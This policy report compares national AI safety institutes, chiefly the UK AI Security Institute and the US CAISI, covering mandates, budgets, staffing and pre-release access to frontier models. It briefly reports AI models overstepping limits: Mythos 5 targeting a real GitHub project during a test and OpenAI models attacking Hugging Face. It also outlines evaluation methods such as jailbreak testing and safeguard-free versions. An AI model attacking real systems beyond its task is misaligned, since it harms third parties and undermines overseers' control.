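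A state may have regulatory powers that its institute lacks. In 2026 the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models with export controls, which long predate any AI institute. The Commerce Department, which includes the center, formally made the decision. Comparing only the institutes' powers would leave out this action, the strongest that any of these governments took against a frontier model that year.

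### Mandates that moved

The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but its testing changed less than the new name implies. It had already been testing whether AI models could help people with cyber attacks and weapons. The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on crime, including ways to prevent people from using AI to make child sexual abuse images.

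The UK government also stated in its press release that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported this alongside Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, was among the critics. Kyle's assurance is plausible for the testing teams but harder to defend for the institute's scope, because a government does not usually announce that a body will avoid a subject unless people expected the body to work on it.

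The American change of June 2025 went further. In 2024 the institute had planned to work on "both near and long-term AI safety challenges", according to a strategy quoted by Araujo and colleagues. Its plans included research on detecting synthetic content and testing models before release. Under Lutnick its stated purpose became to "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping systems secure, and its new tasks included assessing rivals and opposing foreign regulation. Most of the center's tasks still concern evaluation, so they do not support hey.paris's conclusion that it now exists mainly to help AI systems reach the market faster. But the purpose of the evaluations has clearly widened beyond safety to include national advantage.

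The latest American change is an October 2026 plan for three of the center's senior officials to report to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA. But in about April, Lutnick had already invited the two advisers involved, Michael Kratsios for science and Sean Cairncross for cyber security, to manage the center jointly with him, according to a senior Commerce official. The October plan would therefore extend an existing arrangement.

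The Associated Press also reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and that the head of NIST was doubling as its acting director. Its report, carried in English by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cites critics of the move who fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. In late November, the center's mandate, as published in NIST's task list, still did not mention a reporting line to the White House.

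### Formal mandate and actual influence

An institute can have much less influence than its mandate suggests. CAISI is the main federal office for overseeing frontier models, yet in 2026 it was only peripherally involved in the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and in the government's decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the AI policy news outlet Transformer, covers both cases.

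The center did its technical job. It seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline, and its head at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But the decision came out of a contest among people close to the president, including the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who both later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic reopen access. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the center.

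The June 2025 statement promised that the center would cooperate regularly with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department. This formal connection might have given the center more influence, but it evidently did not guarantee a place in the discussions about Mythos. The bureau's head took part in them, while Fall joined technical meetings after the government had already acted.

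The June executive order added little to the center's role. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of developing a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models fall under the framework. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST, is only consulted on the design, and the order does not mention the center. Even that consulting role was added after a May draft, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR, which compared the two versions. The center's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, so the classified cyber tests would have fallen outside it anyway.

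The center's role under the framework is hard to establish because the White House had still not published the text a month after completing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CNA says the center has a role, and Transformer relays a report that it would be "crucial". The leadership of the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, doesn't clarify the center's role either, since none of the four leaders named in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* comes from the Commerce Department.

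The UK institute has no regulatory powers either, but it appears to have considerably more influence. It contributes to regulators' work and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre. One of its leaders, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer also notes that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for the disputed models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the American center.

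That last comparison is weaker than it looks because, according to the same article, the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments in June, so the center may have found weaknesses that never became public. Transformer also argues for a stronger center, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that supports work on AI safety. Transformer's account of who took part in the decisions is more persuasive because it draws partly on separate reporting by Politico and agrees with the June order on who has authority.

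The UK institute could easily lose its influence, which owes much to personal links and the goodwill of successive governments. No law obliges a future prime minister to consult it. The EU AI Office has a stronger claim to companies' attention, but it has yet to build a record of using powers that took effect only in August 2026.

The table below sorts the ten bodies by task. "Main" marks the task that best fits a body's mandate and visible work, "minor" marks any other task it has or performs, and "none" marks a task that appears in neither. "Unclear" means that the mandate leaves open whether the body has the task. The table does not rate how well each body does its work.

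| Body | Testing models | Developing test methods | Doing or funding safety research | Guidance and standards | Linking public bodies | Enforcing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Main | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor | None |
| US | Main | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor | None |
| Japan | Minor | Minor | None | Main | Minor | None |
| Singapore | Minor | Main | Minor | Minor | None | None |
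| South Korea | Minor | Minor | Main | Minor | None | None |
| Canada | Minor | Minor | Main | Unclear | Minor | None |
| France | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor | Main | None |
| EU | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor | Main |
| Australia | Main (planned) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Minor | None |
| India | Unclear | Minor | Main | Minor | Minor | None |

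## How much money and how many staff each institute has

The UK institute has the largest known budget of the ten bodies, £66 million for the financial year 2025/26. The US center receives $10 million a year, although most of the leading AI companies are American. The figures for the other bodies are harder to use because some cover several years, some have no official source, and three bodies are so closely tied to their parent organisations that they may not have separate budgets.

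| Body | Latest known budget | Period | What it covers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £66 million | April 2025 to March 2026 | The institute; excludes £120 million announced in October 2026 | 130 dedicated staff, end of 2024 |
| US | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | October 2025 to September 2026 | The center, not NIST's other AI work | Not confirmed |
| Japan | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | About 23, unofficial |
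| Singapore | About S$10 million a year, unofficial | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| South Korea | 7.21 billion won | 2025 | Operations; 18.8 billion won with a separate research programme | Not confirmed |
| Canada | C$50 million | 2024 to 2029 | Money earmarked for the institute | Not confirmed |
| France | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| EU | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
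| Australia | A$29.9 million | Not confirmed | The planned institute | Not confirmed |
| India | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

"Not confirmed" means the evidence for a figure is missing, not that the figure is zero. Some of these governments may well have the number in their budget papers.

Money and staff are hardest to count for France, the EU and India, because parent or partner bodies presumably pay many of the people who do the work. Counting a parent body's whole budget would greatly overstate what these three spend on AI safety.

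The figures for Singapore and Japan are plausible but weakly supported. Singapore's S$10 million is a little under US$8 million, and both that sum and Japan's 23 people roughly fit CSIS's 2024 estimates. That agreement is some reassurance, but CSIS's estimates could easily rest on the same unofficial numbers.

### From an announcement to an annual budget

Governments often announce funding as a total for several years, so comparing institutes requires annual averages. Canada's C$50 million over five years averages C$10 million a year. The Canadian institute opened in November 2024, more than seven months into the first financial year, so it probably spent less than the average in that year and will have more in later ones. The C$50 million was part of a C$2.4 billion pledge for AI in the April 2024 budget, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, but only the C$50 million belongs in a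 comparison of institutes.

The annual value of Australia's A$29.9 million is uncertain. Australian budgets normally set out spending over four years, which would give about A$7.5 million a year. If the government meant the money for two years, the figure would be about A$15 million a year.

According to an opinion column in Mint, the UK institute got £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The larger sum would cover a little over three and a half years at that rate, so it is almost certainly a multi-year total that includes or follows the smaller one. It would come to £80 million a year over three years, or £60 million a year over four.

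The October 2026 Budget added to the uncertainty. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promises the institute "an additional £120 million" but does not say over how many years, although the same announcement gives the AI Economics Institute £23 million "over the next three years". The industry association techUK, which had lobbied for more money for the AI Security Institute, also gave no period when it repeated the sum after the Budget in *Budget Bytes*. If the £120 million is spread over three years and comes on top of £66 million a year, the institute will have about £106 million a year. Spread over four years, it would bring the annual total to £96 million. Both figures assume that the £66 million continues, which is likely, but the Treasury has not said so explicitly.

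Annual budgets can also include one-off money. The US center's $15 million for fiscal 2026 consists of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across federal agencies. According to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, the loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026. It predates the center's renaming in June 2025 and had a narrower purpose, mainly building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, and writing good practices. The center does all of this anyway, so the loan can fairly be counted as part of its spending in those two years, but not as part of its regular budget, because the money was a loan rather than a grant and the two years ended on 30 September 2026.

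### Grants, computing and company contributions

Two institutes with the same annual budget may spend very different amounts on their own work. South Korea is the clearest case, because its separate research programme costs more than the institute itself. Whether to count that programme depends on what the other country's figure includes. The British institute has funded outside research through its Fast Grants programme, so comparing its total budget with the Korean institute's operating budget alone makes the Korean effort look too small.

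A fair comparison would separate what each institute spends on its own staff and running costs, on computing, and on funding researchers elsewhere. Few institutes publish this breakdown. The Institute for Progress's estimate of what the American center needs gives a rough idea of the proportions, setting aside 10% of staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants and another 8% for computing. An institute that trains its own models or funds a large programme of academic research would need quite a different mix.

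Company contributions are easy to mistake for institute funding. The UK's October 2026 package includes up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models, but these go to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, not to the AI Security Institute. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats. The Treasury lists both bodies under "AI Security", along with a cyber defence programme and a centre for finding vulnerabilities. techUK puts the total for that part of the package at more than £415 million, of which the institute's £120 million is less than a third.

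Credits for using a company's models should not be counted in an institute's cash budget. Their face value is the price the company charges customers, which may be well above what it costs to run the model, and the institute can't use them to pay staff or to test a competitor's model. They are still worth recording as a contribution in kind, partly because an institute that relies on them depends on the companies whose models it tests.

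### Converting the figures

Comparing the budgets requires a common currency. Hürriyet Daily News, a Turkish newspaper, converted the UK's £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, £66 million is about $89 million. ZDNet Korea's conversion of the British budget in 2025 implies about 1,870 won to the pound, so the Korean institute's operating budget was worth roughly $5 million.

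Market exchange rates show what a budget could buy abroad, but an institute buys most of its labour at home, so the table also adjusts for local prices using purchasing power parity. This means dividing each budget by the amount of local currency that buys what one dollar buys in the US, rounded here to 0.67 pounds, 0.8 Singapore dollars, 800 won, 1.18 Canadian dollars and 1.45 Australian dollars. The market rates for Singapore, Canada and Australia are also rounded, to 77, 72 and 65 US cents per local dollar. The last column uses the budgets converted at market rates.

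| Body and annual figure | Market rate, US$ million | Purchasing power, US$ million | Per resident, US cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, £66 million | 89 | 99 | 128 |
| US, $10 million | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Singapore, S$10 million | 7.7 | 12.5 | 126 |
| South Korea, operations | 5.2 | 9 | 10 |
| South Korea, with research programme | 13.5 | 23.5 | 26 |
| Canada, C$10 million | 7.2 | 8.5 | 17 |
| Australia, A$7.5 million (if over four years) | 4.9 | 5.2 | 17 |

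Adjusting for purchasing power changes the Asian figures most. The Korean operating budget is about half the American appropriation at market rates but nearly equal to it in purchasing power, and Singapore's budget overtakes the American one. In ZDNet Korea's comparison, the British budget falls from 17 times the Korean operating budget to about 11 times.

The two columns are best read as a range, because the purchasing power adjustment suits only some kinds of spending. It is based on prices across a whole economy, but cloud computing costs much the same in Seoul as in London, so spending on computing should not be adjusted at all. The adjustment makes sense for administrative staff, and perhaps for most salaries in an institute that hires from local universities. However, a researcher who could work for an American AI company may not accept a salary in line with local prices. An exact figure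 would adjust only the salary part of each budget, which governments would have to publish first.

### How much more the UK spends than the US

Journalists and think tanks give different ratios between the British and American budgets, mainly because they start from different figures. Dividing the British institute's $89 million by the American center's $10 million appropriation gives a ratio of almost nine to one. Including half of the loan raises the American figure to $15 million and lowers the ratio to 5.9. Transformer very likely used this calculation when it wrote in the summer of 2026 that the British institute had "almost six times" the funding, since the $15 million figure appears elsewhere in the same article.

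The Associated Press (2026) wrote on 30 November that the American center gets about an eighth of the British budget, as it had three weeks earlier in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). An eighth implies a British budget of $80 million. At the October exchange rate, £66 million is closer to nine times the American budget, so the AP either rounded loosely or started from a different British figure. It may have used £240 million spread over four years, which is £60 million a year, or almost exactly $80 million, but this is a guess.

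| British figure | American figure | UK budget as a multiple of the US one |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million ($89 million) | $10 million appropriation | 8.9 |
| £66 million ($89 million) | $15 million, with half of the loan | 5.9 |
| £60 million ($80 million), if £240 million covers four years | $10 million appropriation | 8 |
| £106 million ($142 million), if the new £120 million covers three years | $10 million appropriation | 14 |
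| £66 million ($89 million) | $20 million, as in a House bill | 4.4 |
| £66 million ($89 million) | $27 million, as in the president's request | 3.3 |

A ratio of six to one better describes what the two bodies could spend while the loan was available. The American center has been back to its appropriation since October 2026, and the UK has promised more money, so the ratio is now at least eight or nine to one and may soon be higher. The British financial year starts in April and the American one in October, but this hardly affects the ratio because the American appropriation was the same in each year that overlaps with the British figure.

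No plausible choice of inputs closes the gap. Closing it would take roughly $84 million a year, the budget the Institute for Progress recommends for the American center. The think tank describes this sum as on a par with peer organisations. It's a useful estimate of what the center's tasks would cost, but it isn't independent of the British budget, because the think tank checked its staffing assumptions against the UK institute.

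### Spending per person

The UK spends about eleven and a half times as much as Singapore, but it has about 69 million people and Singapore has about 6.1 million, so both spend a little under $1.30 per resident. The United States spends 3 cents per resident counting only the appropriation, or about 4 cents with the loan.

The near-tie between the UK and Singapore in spending per person depends on how it is measured. Singapore's population of 6.1 million includes close to two million foreign workers, students and others without permanent residence. Counting only the 4.2 million or so citizens and permanent residents raises Singapore's figure to around $1.83. Adjusting both countries for purchasing power instead gives about $1.43 for the UK and $2.05 for Singapore. As a share of the economy, however, the UK spends perhaps 1.7 times as much as Singapore. All these comparisons rely on an unofficial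 figure of S$10 million for Singapore, and an error of S$2 million in it would change Singapore's result by a fifth. The safe conclusion is that the two countries make an effort of similar size.

Spending per person is a sensible way for a finance ministry to judge whether its taxpayers contribute a fair share, but it is a misleading measure of capability. The cost of building a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon does not depend on the country's population, so a small country has to spend far more per person than a large one to reach the same capability. Singapore spends $1.26 per person, but its total budget is less than a tenth of Britain's.

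The Institute for Progress calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on its center if it devoted as large a share of its budget to it as the UK does. This seems too high. British public spending is roughly £1.35 trillion a year and US federal spending roughly $7 trillion, which would make the equivalent about $340 million. Reaching $850 million would require a British total of around £540 billion, which is closer to the day-to-day budgets of government departments than to all public spending. Even the lower figure is an imperfect comparison, because the British total includes many services, such as schools, that American states and cities pay for. The broader point still holds, because the American share is tiny on any of these calculations.

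### The American funding debate

Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same amount as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Inflation and rising salaries have reduced what that money buys.

The center could receive less than $10 million in fiscal 2026. Its share appears in the joint explanatory statement, in which Congress tells agencies how to divide the money in a spending law. Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal budgets, quotes the statement as giving NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million for the center. The $55 million is a poor figure for comparing the center with other countries' institutes, because most of it pays for work outside the center.

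The Trump administration requested $27 million for the center for fiscal 2027. The Institute for Progress breaks this down into a base of $11 million and an extra $16 million for rapid tests of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The same budget, published by the Office of Management and Budget, would cut NIST as a whole by $993 million from the $1.85 billion it received for fiscal 2026, so the center would grow while NIST shrank by about half. The cut matters to the center because it relies on NIST for support outside its own budget, including administration and, potentially, extra money. NIST's main research account is worth about $1.1 billion, and according to the Institute for Progress, managers have discretion over roughly 70% of it.

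On 21 April 2026, 26 organisations asked the leaders of the House appropriations committee to raise funding for NIST and the center (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). They included universities, the software company Workday, the Institute for Progress and advocacy groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation. They based their case mainly on competitiveness and did not request a specific amount. OpenAI also asked for more money for the center, according to the Associated Press.

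The main bill on the center's future is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House science committee approved it unanimously in late June. It would write the center into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, a total of $120 million over six years, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation sets an amount that Congress may spend, but only a separate appropriation supplies the money, so the center could stay at $10 million even if the bill becomes law.

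Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying it was not yet possible to know what the center would need. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reports that a House rule stopped attempts to add more, because it prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million for the center. The two accounts differ on whether anyone formally offered an amendment, but the ceiling would explain why one with support from both parties was withdrawn. The science committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher level, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million.

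The sum of $100 million has a history. A broader draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorise the same amount, but it also contains a provision overriding state AI laws that most Democrats consider too sweeping. It is not far from the Institute for Progress's $84 million, which the think tank builds up from individual tasks:

| Task | Annual cost, US$ million |
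|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | 3.5 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | 10.2 |
| Management, support staff, overhead, contracts and computing | Up to 32 |

A second version of the estimate, at $26 million, covers basic evaluations and standards but leaves little capacity for work with industry or other countries. The president requested almost that much. The think tank took into account the spring releases of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but not some later events that have increased the demands on the center.

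Michael Kratsios, the Trump administration's science adviser, told Obernolte at a House hearing in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources". That same week, OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. By then, few of the politicians involved disputed that the center needed more money, but they disagreed about the amount, or at least had no agreed way to work it out.

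The Senate's position was still vague in November. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its spending bill, lists $1.1 billion for NIST, about 40% below the fiscal 2026 total but more than the president requested. The summary includes artificial intelligence among several fields the money should support but does not mention the center. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* also opens with general support for AI research at NIST. The bill itself, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is dated 12 November and marked as a draft for the committee's use.

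The omission from the summary isn't a cut, since the center's $10 million for fiscal 2026 also came from the detailed explanatory text. The Senate draft doesn't settle the center's funding either. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October under a stopgap law, which generally keeps agencies at the previous year's level. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* says the law expires on 11 December and describes funding levels as unsettled. In early December 2026, $10 million was therefore still the right annual figure for the center, while the $20 million, $27 million and $100 million were proposals.

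### What a staff count includes

Institutes can count staff very differently. A headcount may include only employees, or also contractors, part-timers and people on loan from other bodies. The usual way to make counts comparable is to convert them into full-time equivalents, so that two people working half the week count as one, and to list borrowed staff separately. The UK's figure of 130 "dedicated" staff probably excludes people who do occasional work for the institute. Japan's institute sits inside a host agency and coordinates several ministries and research bodies, so its headcount could vary widely depending on who is counted.

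The American center probably has between 20 and 40 staff, based on two rough calculations. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times the center's staff. If that comparison uses the figure of 130 for the British institute, the center has fewer than 43 people. The second calculation uses the Institute for Progress's cost model, which assumes that one employee costs about $350,000 a year. Overhead, contracts and computing bring this to around $450,000, so $15 million would pay for about 33 people and $10 million for about 22. Both calculations could be off, because the British institute may have grown since 2024 and the cost model applies one salary to everybody.

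The British budget works out to about £508,000 ($680,000) per staff member, nearly twice the American cost per employee. Salaries can hardly explain the difference, so the money must also pay for things like computing, contracts and outside research, or the institute had far more than 130 staff by 2025/26. Both are likely. A budget ratio of six to one is therefore compatible with a staff ratio of just over three to one.

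Borrowed staff can make a small institute much larger than its budget suggests. The Institute for Progress proposes that other federal agencies lend employees to the center through non-reimbursable details, in which the home agency keeps paying the salary. Ten such employees would add about $3.5 million worth of work, over a third of the center's appropriation, without changing its budget. Institutes inside universities or large research organisations, such as Singapore's and South Korea's, may get similar help from colleagues, as may France's network.

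Staff can also be moved out of an institute. Under a reported plan, three senior officials of the American center would answer to the White House. This would take them out of the center's management, but they might stay on its payroll, since CNA does not specify who would pay them. Losing three senior officials would be a considerable loss for a body of 20 to 40 people, and an ordinary headcount might not show it.

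### What money cannot buy

More money would help the American center less if it could not pay competitive salaries. The Institute for Progress bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and says that senior researchers would have to earn more under special hiring rules. Kratsios also said at the July hearing that experts in testing AI can easily earn more in the private sector, so he wanted an organisation that could attract them for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government.

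He presented this as a reason for more resources, but the center also needs permission to use them. The House bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the center may hire, and Obernolte offered, then withdrew, an amendment to remove that cap. A center with $100 million and a low limit on expert hires would probably spend much of the money on contractors.

Political decisions can undo recruitment, whatever the salary. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that this was partly because of the White House's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His successor resigned after a few months, and the Associated Press reports other departures. Researchers offered a job at the center might reasonably consider how long it would last as well as what it pays.

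Free access to companies' models also makes institutes' budgets harder to compare. A large test can require many thousands of requests to a model, and an institute that pays the public price for them needs a bigger budget than one whose agreement with the developer covers the cost. No institute appears to regularly publish the value of this free access. An institute with a smaller computing budget but better terms from developers could therefore run more tests than one with a larger budget.

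## Access to AI models before and after release

Whatever its budget, an institute cannot test a model that the developer has not shared. Access varies in depth (how much of the model evaluators can examine and change) and in timing (whether they can start before public release). An institute may get deep access only after release, or shallow access before it, so comparing institutes' access requires knowing both.

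### Grades of access

The public interface is the chat window or programming interface that any customer uses. Evaluators can use it to measure what ordinary users can get out of a model and to try jailbreaks. But if a model declines to explain how to attack a power station, evaluators can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model is harmless, because someone may later find a way past the safeguards.

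Developers can avoid this problem by giving evaluators a version with safeguards switched off. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic disabled the safeguards it uses on its generally released models for the UK institute's cyber evaluation of Mythos 5 in July 2026. Testing a model without safeguards gives a better idea of what it can do, and testing it again with them shows how much of that a user can obtain.

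With access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, evaluators can also run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't watch the tests. They can retrain it to see whether hidden abilities emerge, and study its internal activity. Every institute already has this access to open models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Developers of closed models rarely share the weights, because a thief could use a stolen copy without any of the company's controls.

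Internal information covers what tests of the finished model cannot reveal, such as how the company trained it, what went wrong during development and the results of the company's own tests. Evaluators depend on the company to report this honestly unless they can inspect the original records.

| Access | What evaluators can find out | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What users can obtain, and how well safeguards resist attacks | Abilities behind a refusal |
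| Version without safeguards | The model's abilities, including dangerous ones | Abilities that appear only after retraining |
| Weights | The effects of retraining, and the model's internal activity | How the company trained and uses the model |
| Internal information | Training methods, incidents and the company's own results | Anything the company leaves out |

If testing finds a problem before release, the company can fix it, test again and then decide whether to release the model, a cycle that NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. After release, the company can still add safeguards, but users already have the model. A drawback of early testing is that the company may change the model before releasing it.

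Even tests done before a model's release may now come late. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are emerging earlier, while companies are still developing their models. A company's staff and automated agents may use a model for weeks before any outside evaluator sees it.

### The UK institute's voluntary access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute's access depends on developers' goodwill. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Both are non-binding and cover much besides testing, including the use of AI in public services. Google DeepMind agreed a research memorandum with the institute in December 2025.

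These documents do not reliably show which models the institute has tested. A parliamentary question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that Google DeepMind gave the institute its Gemini 3 model before release, and asks whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in January 2026 that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested.

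The institute's director was more forthcoming in September, when he told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. He also acknowledged that it did not have Anthropic's latest model. Because the government confirms some cases and declines to discuss others, it is impossible to calculate what share of new models the institute sees before release.

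### The US center's agreements

The American institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on risks.

On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements under which Google, xAI and Microsoft would give government scientists new models before deployment to check for security flaws. Reuters found that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website by 11 May (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, carried by CNA). The link first led to an error message and later to the center's own site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal.

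The agreements may still be in force despite the deletion. In the summer, Transformer still listed managing voluntary agreements with developers among the center's duties, and two people familiar with its work said it was continuing to test frontier models. No one appears to have publicly explained the deletion, and the terms of the three agreements are now harder to check. Outsiders can confirm that the companies agreed in May to early testing, but not whether all three have since handed over a model.

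### The American framework for testing before release

The June 2026 executive order added a second voluntary route, which asks companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier version reportedly allowed 90 days, but the administration shortened the period after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A month is enough to run prepared tests but may be too short to investigate a surprising result, especially if the company also needs time to fix problems the testers find.

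The framework's text is unpublished. Companies also need not disclose whether they took part, and neither they nor the government have to release the results, CBS News reported in September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". His statement does not specify which tests the government ran or how long it had to run them.

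Attempts to obtain the text have failed so far. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

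It is also unclear who makes the decisions. In August, senators asked the administration to name the agencies and officials who evaluate models and decide on their release, export and use by foreigners (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They listed the center as one of several candidates, alongside the National Security Agency and the National Security Council. It is not public how the framework relates to the center's own agreements, so a single early test could fall under either or both.

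### The UK–US memorandum and the September request

The UK and the US signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024. They agreed to share research and information about models' risks, planned at least one joint test of a publicly available model, and said they would explore exchanging staff. The memorandum doesn't oblige companies to give either institute anything.

It also did not stop the White House from restricting British access. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

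A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", but Bloomberg called it a change of policy. The June order lends the official's account some support, because it already provided for an exclusive preview for the US government before any other trusted partner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, made this point in June. The British test of Astra before release is also consistent with the official's account, since the US may have finished its review first.

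A rule that the US tests first can leave the UK less time to test a model before release, even if nobody forbids the British test. For example, if a company makes a model available 30 days before release and the American review takes 25, the UK institute has five days unless the company delays the release. The institute could truthfully report pre-release access whether it had five days or 30, but it could do much less work in five.

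According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK institute, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. Mint and others plausibly link the decision to the White House request, but the company gave no explanation at first.

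The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the change followed lobbying by Narayan. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The reports do not make clear whether the US still expects to test first, or whether the institute has since received Mythos 5.1.

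Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The interruption probably lasted longer. For Mythos 5.1, at least 40 days passed between the launch and the reported reversal.

Institutes can also lose access after release. When the US export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 began on 12 June, Anthropic shut both models down. Two weeks later the government let the company release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 ended around the start of July. For more than two weeks, foreign institutes could not rely on even the public interface to test the newest American models.

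### What the other institutes can show

There is much less evidence for the other bodies. An institute marked "not confirmed" in the table may still have unpublicised agreements with the companies.

| Body | Early access to frontier models | Basis for access |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Confirmed for several models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-6 Astra | Voluntary |
| US | Agreements with at least five companies since 2024, current status partly unclear | Voluntary |
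| EU | Not confirmed for the AI Office | Legal power to request access since August 2026 |
| Japan | Not confirmed | Memorandum with Anthropic on cooperation |
| Singapore | Not confirmed; it had tested a frontier model by September 2024 | Not confirmed |
| South Korea | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Canada | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| France | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

Anthropic signed the memorandum with Japan's institute in October 2025, when the company opened an office in Tokyo. The agreement to cooperate on evaluation methods is useful to the institute, which mainly writes guidance, but it is not evidence that the institute tests models before release. Singapore's early test is evidence of technical ability, but the Centre for Future Generations, which reported the test, does not make clear what kind of access the developer provided.

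The European case suggests that legal powers do not guarantee quick access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only after months of talks and still lacked access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ENISA is separate from the AI Office and lacks its powers. Still, the EU's cyber testers had to negotiate for a model that the UK institute was already evaluating in July.

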